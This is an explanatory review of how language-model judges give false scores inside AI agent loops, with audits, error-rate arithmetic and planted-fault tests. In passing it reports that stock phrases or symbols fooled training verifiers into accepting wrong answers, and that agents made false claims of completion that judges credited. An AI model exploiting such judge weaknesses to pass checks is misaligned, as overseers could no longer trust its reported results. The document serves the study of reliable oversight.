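# False scores from language-model judges in agent loops: how they are measured and whether agents recover

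## How a judge works inside an agent loop, and what counts as a false score

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a database or a command line, to work through a task in many steps. A judge is another language model, or a separate call to the same one, that scores what the agent has done. Developers use judges because nobody can read every step of thousands of runs, and because many tasks have no automatic test for whether the work is right. The judge may also make mistakes, such as crediting progress that did not happen or rejecting real progress. When its score guides the agent, these mistakes affect the agent's work.

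Some researchers measure how often judges are wrong, by comparing their scores with an independent record of what happened. Others measure how often agents recover from an error and how many steps that takes. The two groups rarely cite the same quantities, and even within each group the same word can have opposite meanings.

### One pass of the loop

The agent starts with a goal and an initial observation of its environment. It writes reasoning, takes an action (such as a click, a query or a file edit) and gets back an observation, such as a screenshot or an error message. The action and the resulting observation make up one step, and the full sequence of steps on one task is a run, which many papers call a trajectory or a trace. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) defines the record after step *t* as the initial observation plus the reasoning, action and observation from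 every step so far. The agent chooses its next action based on the goal and that record.

A judge may score an agent's work after each step, after a turn of several steps, or once at the end. It receives the goal, some or all of the record, and usually a scoring guide, and it returns a number or a pass-or-fail verdict, often with a short reason. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents the ordinary case as a function, ŷ = J(*x*, *C*), where *x* is the thing under judgment, *C* is the context supplied with it and ŷ is the verdict. The judge can base its score only on *x*, *C* and what the model learned in training. The survey is mainly about judges that can gather more evidence by running code or querying a database before they decide.

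Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a loop of this kind built in. The user types a condition, such as that all tests in a folder pass. According to Anthropic, after each turn the software sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which classifies the condition as met, not yet met, or impossible to meet. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes the evaluator sending the agent back to work until the agent reaches the goal or a cap on the number of turns.

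The loop uses that verdict as a stopping signal. A false "met" ends the run with the work unfinished. If the agent has also declared the task done, the run is a false success, meaning that the agent reports completion but the state of the environment shows otherwise. A false "not yet met" uses extra turns and may lead the agent to change work that was already right. A false "impossible" ends the run on a task the agent could have finished.

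The same verdict also serves as feedback, because the agent uses the judge's reason to guide its next turn. A mistaken complaint leads the agent to try to fix work that was already correct, while mistaken approval leaves a fault in place for later steps to build on.

In other systems the score acts as a gate, which keeps or discards the agent's change. If the gate keeps a bad change, the next change builds on it, and if it discards a good one, that progress is lost. Park and Choi (2026) tested this arrangement experimentally in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*

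The score can also be a training reward, which adjusts the agent's weights to make highly scored behaviour more likely. A false score then harms later runs on other tasks. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on training with automatic verifiers, collects cases in which a single symbol or a stock opening phrase was enough to get wrong answers accepted. These tricks raised the average false acceptance rate of two 2024 models, to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. A model that happens to write such a phrase during training is rewarded for repeating it.

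### Four causes of a false score

A false score is a judge's score that disagrees with the ground truth, whatever the cause. The ground truth is the independent record researchers check the score against, which may be a database state, a fault they planted, a test, or an expert's label. At least four causes can produce this disagreement, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

The judge may invent its evidence, for example by passing a coding run on the grounds that the test suite ran cleanly when no test appears in the record. Evaluator hallucination, in the strict sense, is a false score that rests on evidence the judge made up or that contradicts the material it was given. Documented cases are hard to find. The closest are the "unsupported positive judgments" in *OmniStepBench* (2026), such as points for an empty output.

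A judge can also give a false score because it never received the decisive evidence. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a study that plants faults in runs on medical-record systems, uses the term "view" for the part of a run that the judge receives. If a fault leaves the view unchanged, the faulty run and the clean run look identical to the judge, and its verdicts on the two cannot differ on average. For example, if the agent orders the wrong dose at step 4 but its closing message is the same as it would have been for the right dose, a judge that reads only that message cannot detect the error, however capable the model. *trajectory-judge* (2026) demonstrates the same limit on a simulated support desk. The evaluator in Claude Code has a similar limit because it runs no commands and opens no files, so Anthropic advises users to choose conditions that the agent's own output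 can demonstrate.

Agreement between an agent and its judge proves little when both rely on the same evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent and a judge that reach the same wrong conclusion because both rely on one stale source. Using a different judge model helps only if the new model makes mistakes in different places, and a judge is most useful when it reads evidence that the agent did not use.

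More evidence does not help a judge that misreads what it already has. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report on production systems, describes a judge that rated codebases from 1 to 5. It gave a 4 to a library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. The judge had found the relevant code and could describe it, but misjudged its quality. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) similarly found that some judges, even when given the true future screens that an agent's actions would lead to, misjudged whether those screens satisfied the task.

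The fourth cause is the software that turns the judge's answer into a score. In an early prototype that Wahi describes, a model rewrote the judge's instructions to make its scores agree better with human ratings, but replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. Without the guide, the judge returned prose instead of ratings, and the software silently filled in a 3 on every dimension. Those 3s were closer to the human ratings than the original judge's mix of 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the gate promoted the broken instructions. Scoring software has also failed on correct work. When an agent returned correct findings as a list, the scoring script crashed because it expected another format.

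The ground-truth labels can also be wrong. Wahi reports a data pipeline that marked contract clauses as compliant whenever a certain string was missing, even where the human reviewer had written that the clause broke the rules. As a result, an agent that correctly flagged missing tax clauses was counted as wrong. A study that used labels like these would count some correct scores as false.

Real cases do not always fit under one cause. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which checks judges of web agents, describes a judge that passed a run and wrote that the agent had successfully applied a filter, because the agent's own reasoning had misled it. One could call this invented evidence or a misreading, and if a judge works without screenshots, the missing images may be the actual cause. Telling these causes apart requires the judge's exact input and written reason, but most studies publish only a rate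 of disagreement.

Papers use many names for a judge passing faulty work, including false accepts, false passes, leniency and false certification. Some of these names refer to narrower quantities. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026), the false certification rate is the share of faulty cases that the judge passed when the record was shortened, out of those it had correctly rejected with the full record. This comes close to isolating the effect of missing evidence, though some verdicts may change only because the judge is inconsistent between readings. It does not measure the share of all faulty cases that the judge would pass.

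### The error rates

An invented example fixes the terms. A judge scores 200 steps, of which 160 are sound and 40 are faulty.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound steps | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Faulty steps | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Total | 158 | 42 | 200 |

The judge is right on 144 + 26 = 170 steps, an accuracy of 85%. This is only five percentage points above the 80% that a judge would score by accepting every step.

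The false acceptance rate is the share of faulty steps that the judge accepts (14 of 40, or 35%). The false rejection rate is the share of sound steps that it rejects (16 of 160, or 10%). Recall is the share of cases of a given kind that the judge correctly identifies. Its recall of faults is 26 of 40, or 65%, which is 100% minus the false acceptance rate. Precision is the share of verdicts of a given kind that are right. The judge is right in 26 of its 42 rejections, a precision of 62%, and in 144 of its 158 acceptances, a precision of 91%.

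Recall alone is easy to inflate, because a judge that rejects everything catches every fault. An average can also hide how the errors are distributed. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests checking programs that language models write. For each model, between 88% and 96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every test case of their task, so the average false rejection rate describes hardly any of the programs well.

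The false-acceptance rate depends on the denominator. In the example, 14 false acceptances are 35% of the faulty steps but 7% of all steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* separates these rates by writing the chance that work is wrong and gets accepted as the chance that it is wrong times the chance that the judge accepts wrong work. A better agent paired with the same judge lowers the share of all steps that are falsely accepted, although the judge has not improved.

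In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a verifier checked 229 finished runs on retail tasks and rejected 83 of the 137 wrong ones and 16 of the 92 correct ones. It therefore accepted 39% of the wrong runs and rejected 17% of the correct ones, and 84% of its rejections were right. The paper reports a false-pass rate of 21% because it divides by all 229 runs rather than only the 137 wrong ones, and leaves out six accepted failures in which the agent never claimed to have finished the task.

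Papers on judges disagree about what counts as a "positive", which in statistics means whatever a test is looking for. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, look for failures, so their false positive is a sound case that the judge rejected. In *Checking the Checkers*, a positive is an answer judged correct, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the judge accepted. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) likewise calls the rejection of a correct solution a false negative, whereas for Rohlfs and colleagues a false negative would be a failure that the judge accepted. Duan and colleagues count an error from which the agent does not recover as a positive. The following sections therefore describe all figures as acceptances or rejections, whatever terms the sources use.

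*FinVerify* (2026), a study of checks on financial agents, avoids the problem by counting true and false accepts and true and false rejects directly. It also allows the judge to abstain. Accuracy then covers only the cases the judge decided, so a judge could score well by abstaining on every difficult case. The study therefore also reports the share of cases decided.

A judge's errors accumulate over a run. Suppose the 200 steps come from ten runs, each with twenty steps, four of them faulty. If the judge's errors are independent, it has about an 18% chance (0.65⁴) of catching all four faults in a run, and so about an 82% chance of missing at least one. By the same calculation, it has an 81% chance of rejecting at least one of the sixteen sound steps. A judge with 85% accuracy per step would therefore score very few runs without a mistake.

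Independence is a strong assumption, though. If the four faults are so similar that the judge accepts either all of them or none, the chance that at least one passes drops to 35%. But dependence also makes repeated checks less effective. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses a loop in which the agent retries until the judge accepts. The chance that the accepted attempt is wrong is the probability of an attempt being wrong and accepted, divided by the probability of any attempt being accepted. With the rates above and one attempt in five faulty, that is 0.07 / 0.79, or about 9%. Requiring two acceptances would cut it to under 4% if the two checks were independent. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same step, the figure stays at 9%. Adding other models may also help less than expected. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine frontier judges together carry about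 two effective votes.

### Why most alarms can be false

The precision of rejections depends heavily on how common faults are. The judge in the example catches 65% of faults and rejects 10% of sound steps. With the same error rates, but only 20 faulty steps out of 2,000, it would reject 13 faulty steps and 198 sound ones, and its precision would fall from 62% to 6%.

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI products for schoolteachers and pupils, saw this effect in practice. Rohlfs and colleagues describe 21 evaluators there, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as factual error, flattery or a truncated answer, and sends what it flags to human analysts. These evaluators judge single responses rather than an agent's steps, but the same arithmetic applies to both. On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, the original evaluators raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were right, a precision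 of 0.6%. Only about 8% of their roughly 52,000 verdicts were false rejections, but real failures were so rare that the false rejections far outnumbered the correct flags.

The team made three changes. It failed a response only if the same judge failed it on every one of up to five readings, chose the judge model separately for each evaluator, and rewrote the scoring guides to reserve failure for clear and material cases. Afterwards, the evaluators raised 88 flags, of which 43 were correct, a precision of 49%.

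A stricter standard for rejection can be expected to let more faults through. To check for this, the team built 570 synthetic responses with blatant failures, and the revised evaluators caught all of them. But some evaluators were tested on as few as 12 of these responses, which puts the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate at 73.5%, and nobody measured how many moderate failures now pass. The team also tuned the evaluators on the same benchmark that supplies the before-and-after figures, and it audited the early flags partly by fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand. The paper is also inconsistent about 20 of the later flags, which were for incomplete answers. They are described as false alarms in the main text and as confirmed failures in a table caption. The change is large enough that its direction is hardly in doubt, but the 49% figure is uncertain.

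### What it means to recover

After a false score or an error, three different things may come right again, and a study of one says little about the others.

The judge's later scores can recover. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to one judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in one day, and an investigation found that the measurement was at fault. If the scores had returned to normal the next day, the judge would have recovered, even though nothing had been wrong with the work it scored.

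Duan and colleagues record whether the state of the work recovers after an error. For each error they mark the step at which it begins, the step (if any) at which the agent visibly recognises the problem, and the earliest step at which the environment shows that the error or its effect is gone. In one of their examples, an agent on an airline's website selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3. It types "SEA" there at step 4, notices the mistake at step 5 and reopens the airline's site at step 8 to resume the search. Recovery within *k* steps means that the error or its effect is gone no more than *k* steps after the error occurred, so this agent recovered within five steps. An agent can also recover without visibly recognising the problem, as when it drifts out of an unproductive loop without remarking on it, and *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) finds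 that agents which do recognise an earlier error seldom repair the task completely.

The final outcome is separate from whether the agent corrects its mistake. An agent may restore a record it deleted by mistake and still fail because a customer has meanwhile received the wrong confirmation, or because another error remains. It can also leave a mistake uncorrected and succeed if the mistake didn't affect the result.

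Recovery times are also hard to measure because runs end. If an error occurs at step 28 and is still in place when the run stops at step 30, we know only that recovery would have taken more than two steps, if it happened at all. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Duan and colleagues label these errors as not recovered within the observed trace, and they compute recovery times only from errors that did recover. A typical time calculated that way tends to be too short, since slow recoveries are more likely to be cut off by the end of a run. Treating every unresolved error as permanent has the opposite problem, because the agent might have recovered from some of them in a longer run.

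The standard statistical corrections assume that when observation stops is unrelated to how recovery was going. Agent runs often violate this assumption because an error can end the run. This happens when an agent wrongly treats its task as finished, or when a judge falsely accepts the work.

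## Audits of false scores: what judges got wrong and why

Researchers have to examine individual cases to find out why a judge was wrong. Two teams did this for their own judges. In two other instances, researchers traced misleading results to the software around the judge or to the question it had to answer.

### A judge that checks each line of working

In *Dual-Track CoT*, Patil, Ramesh and Chatterjee (2026) tested whether a small language model solves school mathematics problems more reliably when a judge checks each line of its working. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) The solver and the judge are copies of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The team fine-tuned the solver on worked solutions and the judge on reasoning steps with quality ratings. The solver has no tools or environment, so each step is a line of reasoning, and the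 ground truth is the researchers' own reading of the mathematics.

The solver is given the problem and the steps accepted so far, and writes the next step. The judge gives that step a score from 0 to 3 and a sentence of feedback. A step that scores 2 or 3 is added to the record. After a 0 or 1, the solver tries again with the feedback as a hint. If the step keeps scoring 0 or 1, the loop accepts it after a fixed number of retries so that it cannot run forever. A wrong step in the finished record may therefore be one that the judge rejected.

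The loop can work as intended. In a problem about a traveller named Henry, the solver calculated the distance between two stops as 60 − 45 = 15 miles. The judge gave this a 0 and supplied the whole correct calculation, 40 − 15 = 25 miles, which the solver copied. But the judge's explanation described the 40 miles as the distance before the first stop, although the subtraction only makes sense if they are the miles left after it.

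In three problems, the judge rejected a sound opening step. In problem 1, the solver had set up the calculation correctly, but the judge asked for different logic, which steered the solver away from a simple solution. In problem 45, a low score and vague feedback led to unnecessary revisions. In problem 8, which involves a download with a pause in the middle, the judge called a reasonable first step illogical and gave an irrelevant hint about "load". The solver then treated "load" as an average rate and divided the file size by the elapsed time, when it should have added up the time before and after the pause.

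Problem 8 is the study's best evidence that a false rejection caused a later error, because the error repeats the hint's wording. But nobody reran the problem without the hint, and the solver made similar mistakes on other problems about motion and time, so it might have made this error anyway.

According to Patil and colleagues, the judge more often accepted steps that were fluent but wrong. In problem 39, the solver misunderstood average speed throughout, and the judge approved step after step. In problem 16, the solver correctly calculated the profits on jewellery and gadgets, then subtracted one from the other although the question asked for the total. The judge accepted the subtraction as a correct comparison. It also accepted invented calendar years in a problem that gave only people's ages, because the sums based on those years were consistent.

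According to the researchers, the judge checks the arithmetic and wording of a step but loses track of the question. This explanation fits most of their examples, but not all. In problem 46, the judge approved 5 × 2/5 = 4, which is an arithmetic error. In problem 2, it accepted 0.15 as the value of 150%, and that mistake carried through the rest of the solution.

A correct rejection did not always help either. In problem 47, the judge correctly rejected an equation for leaving out 23 sticky notes. The solver resubmitted the same equation several times until the judge raised the score and accepted it. In problem 44, the judge gave a faulty step a low score but criticised the wrong part of it, so the error stayed. A count of false scores would miss the problem 44 case because the low score was correct.

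One version of the loop could also make a false rejection permanent, because it stores the numbers and operators of any step that scored 0 or 1 and automatically rejects later steps that match. The team saw no harm from this in its results. At every token budget, accuracy with the store was the same as without it or two percentage points higher, which is one problem out of 50.

This error analysis is qualitative. The three researchers divided the 50 runs between them and labelled the poor solutions by type of error, but they published neither totals nor a check of whether they agreed on the labels. The problems they name are only examples, so they can't be used to calculate a false acceptance or false rejection rate. The only published numbers are for final answers. The full loop solved 36 of the 50 problems, the fine-tuned solver without a judge solved 34, and the original model, writing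 its whole solution in one go, solved 39. With so few problems, these differences could easily be due to chance, and there is no clear sign that the judge helped.

### 143 unsupported scores in OmniStepBench

*OmniStepBench* audited its judge on a much larger scale. It ran 42 models on up to 233 tasks each, for 9,218 runs in total. Fixed rules scored more than half of these, and a judge, Qwen3.5-VL-Plus, contributed to the other 4,096 scores. The judge received the task, a summary of the run, the files the agent produced and a scoring guide. Scoring took place after the runs ended, so a false score could distort the ranking of models but could not mislead an agent.

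In the first stage of the audit, software measured four features of every run that had received a positive score from the judge: how much text the agent wrote, whether it wrote a file, whether it called a tool, and how many tokens it used. The software flagged 182 scores where these features suggested that the agent had done little work. In the second stage, another judge, Claude Opus 4.6, read the full run, the files, the scoring guide, and the first judge's score and reason. It found 143 of the flagged scores unsupported as a whole, and these were changed to zero. The other 39 were left unchanged.

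The researchers sorted the 143 into five patterns. "Local" refers to 12 models they ran on a single graphics card with a short context window, and "hosted" refers to 30 commercial models.

| Pattern | What the judge gave credit for | Local | Hosted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock loop | A run that repeated itself until it ran out of context, with the task unfinished | 86 | 0 | 86 |
| Rubric leakage | An answer that appeared in the scoring guide, not in the agent's output | 12 | 14 | 26 |
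| Pseudo-tool-call credulity | A tool call that the agent wrote as text but never executed | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Output instability | Incomplete or malformed output | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Timeout with credit | A run that ran out of time | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | | 124 | 19 | 143 |

In one example of rubric leakage, an agent was asked to find odd values in a table of places and replied that it had detected none. The scoring guide listed two, an impossibly large area and a population of 1. The judge wrote that the agent had correctly identified both, and compared the guide's wording with a sentence it attributed to the agent but that does not appear in the agent's answer.

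In an example of a tool call written as text, the agent had to identify the author of a book in a picture and save the author's cause of death in answer.txt. It wrote the right answer inside a line that looked like a command to create the file. The line was ordinary text, so no file was created, but the judge gave full marks. That score would have been right if the task had only asked for the answer, but the file would have been missing for any later step that needed it.

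The audit overturned 143 of the 4,096 scores that involved the judge, or 3.5%. This share is not a false acceptance rate, which can't be calculated because the researchers do not report the number of faulty runs or even the number of positive scores. The share also differed widely between the two groups of models. The published counts of tasks and models imply that about 1,241 of the judge's scores went to local models and 2,855 to hosted ones. By those counts, the audit overturned 10% of the scores for local models and 0.7% of those for hosted ones. Without the audit, the benchmark would have made the local models, the weaker group, look better than they were relative to the hosted ones.

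The figure of 143 has limits even as a count of unsupported scores. The audit covered only positive scores, so it could not find any false rejections. It also reviewed only runs that looked nearly empty, so it would have missed a long, busy run with a wrong result. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the flagged runs. It was also one of the 42 models under test, so it may have reviewed scores for its own runs.

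Human experts independently scored 100 runs, which provides a partial check on the audit. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first judge's scores differed from the experts' by 0.098 on average, and the audited scores differed by 0.049. This suggests that the corrections mostly went in the right direction. But the averages do not show how many of the 143 decisions the experts would have agreed with, because correctly overturning about five of the 100 scores would be enough to halve the error.

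### A default score that beat the judge

The second judge in OmniStepBench had real scores to review, but the broken judge in Wahi's prototype had given none, so the software filled in 3s. Those 3s were still selected because they lowered the average error from 0.96 to 0.92 points.

A program that gives every codebase the same score can do better on this measure than a useful judge. Suppose human reviewers rate five codebases 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and a judge rates them 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. The judge ranks them correctly but scores each one a point too high, so its average error is 1. A program that always returns 3 has an average error of 0.6, even though its scores don't depend on the code. Wahi's original judge was too generous in the same way.

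The share of replies from which the software could read a rating had fallen to zero, and so had the spread of the scores. Checking these two simple measures would have exposed the fault. If the software had treated unreadable replies as abstentions, as FinVerify does with undecided cases, there would have been no scores from the broken judge to compare. Wahi's later system tests each rewritten prompt before use and rejects it if the required output format has changed.

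Wahi is inconsistent about how the fault was found. In the text, Wahi attributes the discovery to a human audit alone, but a table of changes that the automatic checks stopped includes the same incident.

The same report describes a later attempt by Wahi's team to improve a judge of code quality on 54 codebases. The first version matched the reference rating on 25 of them, and four rewrites of the scoring guide matched between 23 and 25. The team then left the guide alone and made the judge write its reason before its score, and matches rose to 28. Wahi's explanation is that when a judge gives its score first, it writes a reason to fit that score. If so, auditors who read that reason do not learn how the judge arrived at the score.

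The evidence for this is thin. The improvement over the first version is only three codebases, based on single runs. For 39 of the 54 codebases, the reference ratings came from a model that the team had tuned to agree with human engineers.

### Reports of an error counted as errors

A judge can also follow its instructions accurately and still produce a misleading score. In June 2026, Carson Rodrigues published a preprint on teams of three agents that plan a trip together. It reported that a team's hallucination rate rose from 0.492 to 0.658 when every agent saw everything its teammates wrote. Rodrigues interpreted this as contamination, with one agent's false belief spreading to the others, but has since withdrawn that interpretation in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026).

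In the experiment, one agent books the travel, a second writes the itinerary and a third advises on things like weather and restaurants. The booking agent is given the wrong destination and airport and told to repeat them in every update. A judge compares each output with six facts about the trip and flags every fact that the output contradicts. The judge is told to count any incompatible statement, so if the itinerary agent writes that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task specifies Barcelona, the judge flags the destination as wrong, even though the agent correctly reported the error.

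The June runs had saved only the judge's summaries, so nobody can re-score them. Rodrigues used the saved outputs of a later, unpublished version of the experiment in which the original judge had found a similar increase. Three newer judges from different companies labelled each fact in each output as wrong and asserted as the agent's own claim, wrong but attributed to someone else, correct, or absent. Rodrigues used the majority label, and had fixed the rules for interpreting the result before the judges saw any output. The rates below are average shares of the six facts, for agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5.

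| | No messages between agents | All outputs shared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge: any incompatible statement | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| New labels: wrong value attributed to someone else | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| New labels: wrong value asserted by the agent | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |

Almost all of the increase came from agents reporting the error. Of the 50 outputs in which the other two agents had seen the booking agent's messages, 49 attributed the wrong destination to someone else and one gave the correct destination, so none asserted the wrong one. The small fall in asserted errors is compatible with no change (95% confidence interval −0.046 to +0.004).

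The size of the increase also fits this explanation. The booking agent's two teammates wrote five of every eight outputs that the judge scored, and the wrong booking affects two of the six facts, the destination and the airport. If each of those outputs mentioned both wrong values without adopting either, the rate would rise by 5/8 × 2/6, or 0.208. On the new labels, the teammates' reports of these two facts added 0.204 to the rate.

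The original judge exaggerated errors even when agents exchanged no messages. It flagged the trip length in every output by the itinerary agent, whose data covered only part of the trip. According to the new labels, that agent asserted a wrong length in 5% of its outputs and merely reported the mismatch in 92%.

If a score like this were used as a gate or a reward, it would favour agents that keep quiet about a teammate's mistake. It would also penalise agents when they notice false information, which is often the first step towards recovery.

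The re-score also has weaknesses: its labels come from language models, no human has checked them yet, and only ten runs had full sharing. A later set had 40 runs per condition and used two Claude models as judges. Sharing reduced asserted errors by 0.051 when a fact counted only if both judges called it asserted, but increased them by 0.016 when one judge was enough. With agents based on Llama, two of 40 teammate outputs adopted the wrong destination. Some contamination is possible, but these results put it far below the original 0.265.

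The follow-up work also had a problem similar to Wahi's default score. One of the Claude judges often wrote out its reasoning first and reached its length limit before labelling every fact. The analysis counted each missing label as "no error". Under one wording of the instructions, 442 of 648 replies lacked a readable label for at least one fact, and sharing all outputs appeared to reduce even the mentions of wrong values. Rodrigues attributes this apparent reduction mostly to the truncated replies.

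### Which cause explains which failure

Of the four causes of false scores, invented evidence best explains the 26 cases of rubric leakage. One judge credited an agent with finding two anomalies and attributed to it a sentence the agent had not written. This meets the strict definition of evaluator hallucination.

Missing evidence may explain some of the other scores in OmniStepBench. The first judge read only a summary of each run, and a summary could easily leave out that an agent had repeated itself or run out of time. Without those summaries, we can't tell whether the judge lacked evidence or misread it in the 86 deadlock loops. The scores for unexecuted tool calls look like misreading, because the judge also received the files the agent had produced and could have seen that answer.txt was not among them.

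The judge's errors in Dual-Track CoT are also misreadings. The judge was given the problem and all the accepted steps, which was enough to determine that a question about total profit calls for addition, so a fuller record would not have helped.

The scoring software caused the errors in Wahi's default 3s and in the truncated labels that Rodrigues's analysis counted as "no error". In both cases, it recorded a judgment that the judge had not made.

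Rodrigues's original judge does not fit any of the four. It had the evidence and mostly read it correctly, and the software recorded its answer. But its instructions told it to check whether an output contained a wrong value, while the study was meant to measure whether the agent asserted that value. A better judge would not have solved this, because when Rodrigues counted every mention of a wrong value in the three newer judges' labels, most of the original increase returned (0.200).

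## Testing judges with planted faults

An audit can find only the false scores that someone thinks to look for, and it usually leaves the total number of faulty runs unknown. Researchers can avoid both problems by planting the faults themselves. They take a correct run, insert one known fault, and run the judge on both versions. They then know exactly which run is faulty, at which step and in what way, and the judge's verdict on the correct run shows what the verdict would have been without the fault. Software engineers have checked test suites this way for about half a century, and call it mutation testing.

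### A support desk with 300 known faults

For *trajectory-judge*, Hadi Mohammadi built a simulated support desk that handles refund requests for an online shop. A fixed script plays the agent. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the item's refund policy and checks eligibility. It then refunds the authorised amount or escalates the case, and finally replies. Some requests qualify for a full refund and some for a refund minus a restocking fee. The agent must escalate the rest, because the refund window has closed, the item is non-refundable, the order belongs to someone else, or the shop has already refunded it.

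The desk's software allows mistakes. Like a real payment system, it will refund an order even if nobody checked whether the order was eligible. A program plants each fault by changing one step of a correct run and replaying the run, so the desk's software produces every response. The set has 400 runs, with 100 clean ones and 50 for each of six faults.

| Planted fault | Right refund or escalation? | Reply changed? |
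|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Yes | No |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | Yes | No |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | Only if no fee applies | No |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | No | No |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | No | Yes |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | Yes |

Mohammadi calls a fault silent if the run still ends in the right refund or escalation, and loud if it doesn't. By this definition, 175 of the faults are silent and 125 are loud. An invented promise counts as silent even though it misleads the customer, because the text of the reply isn't part of the definition.

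### High recall without any detection

One judge, Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024 with 14 billion parameters, saw only the request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six faults leave that reply unchanged from the clean parent, so this judge cannot detect them. Its recall on those four was still 34%, 34%, 74% and 76%.

The judge achieved this by rejecting many replies that had no fault. Among the clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee and 10 of 16 orders that the shop had already refunded, but none of the 50 other escalations. The two faults with the highest recall can only occur when a refund is due, and the judge flagged most of those runs whether or not they had a fault. The other two faults occur in all kinds of request, including those it never flagged.

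Paired discrimination removes this effect. It is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags minus the share of their clean parents that it flags:

Δ = (1/*n*) Σ [*ŷ*(faulty run) − *ŷ*(clean parent)]

Here *n* is the number of pairs, and *ŷ* is 1 if the judge flags a run and 0 if it doesn't. A judge that flags every faulty run and no parent scores +1. A judge that flags 38 of 50 faulty runs has a recall of 76%, but if it also flags 38 of their 50 parents, its paired discrimination is 0. The reply-only judge's paired discrimination was 0 on all four faults that it could not see.

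The judge's recall has to be compared with its false rejection rate on clean runs of the same requests. Subtracting its false rejection rate across all clean runs (33%) from its recall (76%) would still have left 43 points that looked like real detection.

Recall can overstate how well a judge notices harmful errors even when loud and silent faults are scored separately. The reply-only judge had a recall of 84% on loud faults and 45% on silent ones. After pairing with the clean parents, the figures were +0.39 for loud faults and +0.05 for silent ones, and all of this came from the two faults that change the reply. For more than half of its flags on loud faults (55 of 105), the judge had read exactly the same text as for the clean parent.

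Recall was also unstable. Mohammadi first ran the judges in August 2026, then repeated the test in October with the same model and prompt but a newer version of the software that runs the model. The reply-only judge's recall on the four invisible faults fell to between 20% and 26%, a drop of 54 percentage points for one fault. Paired discrimination stayed at 0.

Llama-3.1-8B, which could read every step, had the highest recall of any judge in the study, at 99%. But it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 clean ones, and its paired discrimination was −0.01.

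### What the judge reads and what it has to check

Qwen2.5-14B did far better when Mohammadi showed it every step and told it to check each one against the desk's written procedure. It flagged all 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. But with only 100 clean runs, the 95% confidence interval for its false rejection rate extends to 3.6%. If the rate were that high and 5% of real runs were faulty, only about 55% of its rejections would be right.

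This judge had more evidence than the reply-only judge and different instructions. In October, Mohammadi tested the effects of the evidence and the instructions separately, after publishing his predictions. The table gives paired discrimination on the 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged.

| What the judge read | Asked to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply only | 0.00 | −0.01 |
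| Every step | +0.69 | +1.00 |

No instruction helped when the model couldn't see the agent's steps. Once it could, it did fairly well even when asked only about the reply. It flagged all 100 refunds that skipped the eligibility check or paid the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. Those last two faults affect only how the agent looked for the policy, so a judge asked about the reply could reasonably ignore them.

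Giving the judge the steps did not make it check the reply against them. On invented promises, its paired discrimination in August was +0.18, barely above the reply-only judge's +0.16. It caught an invented 10-euro voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three promises only once in 42 runs. In one of these runs, the reply contained a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The judge went through all six steps and concluded, with a confidence of 0.92, that the agent had followed the procedure. Missing evidence cannot explain these errors, because the judge had the full record. Its instructions also included a rule against unsupported claims. In at least 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented promise in its written reason and accepted it. The tests do not show whether the model's limited ability or the wording of the prompt caused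 the errors.

Majority voting did not help. Mohammadi had the same model read each run three times, which tripled the cost. The majority vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases the model missed the promise in all three readings.

### How far the support desk generalises

Reply-only judges detect none of these faults, whichever model is used, because the faults don't change the reply. The test doesn't show how often this matters in practice, because Mohammadi chose the faults, two thirds of which leave the reply unchanged, and real agents may make a different mix of mistakes.

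To find out, he let Qwen2.5-14B handle 60 requests. A rule-based checker marked 13 of these runs as faulty, and in all 13 the agent stopped too early, which does affect the reply. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of them, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops. The planted version ends with a message that the agent is still looking into the matter. In the seven runs the judge missed, the agent's reply read as though it had resolved the case. The sample is small, the checker cannot detect two of the six faults, and the same model was both agent and judge. Still, the gap suggests natural faults can be harder to spot than planted ones of the same type.

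The +1.00 therefore applies to one small, older model on runs of about six steps, with one fault each and a written procedure to check them against. A stronger model might also catch the invented promises, but longer tasks without a fixed procedure could be harder even for it.

### Faults in research agents' work

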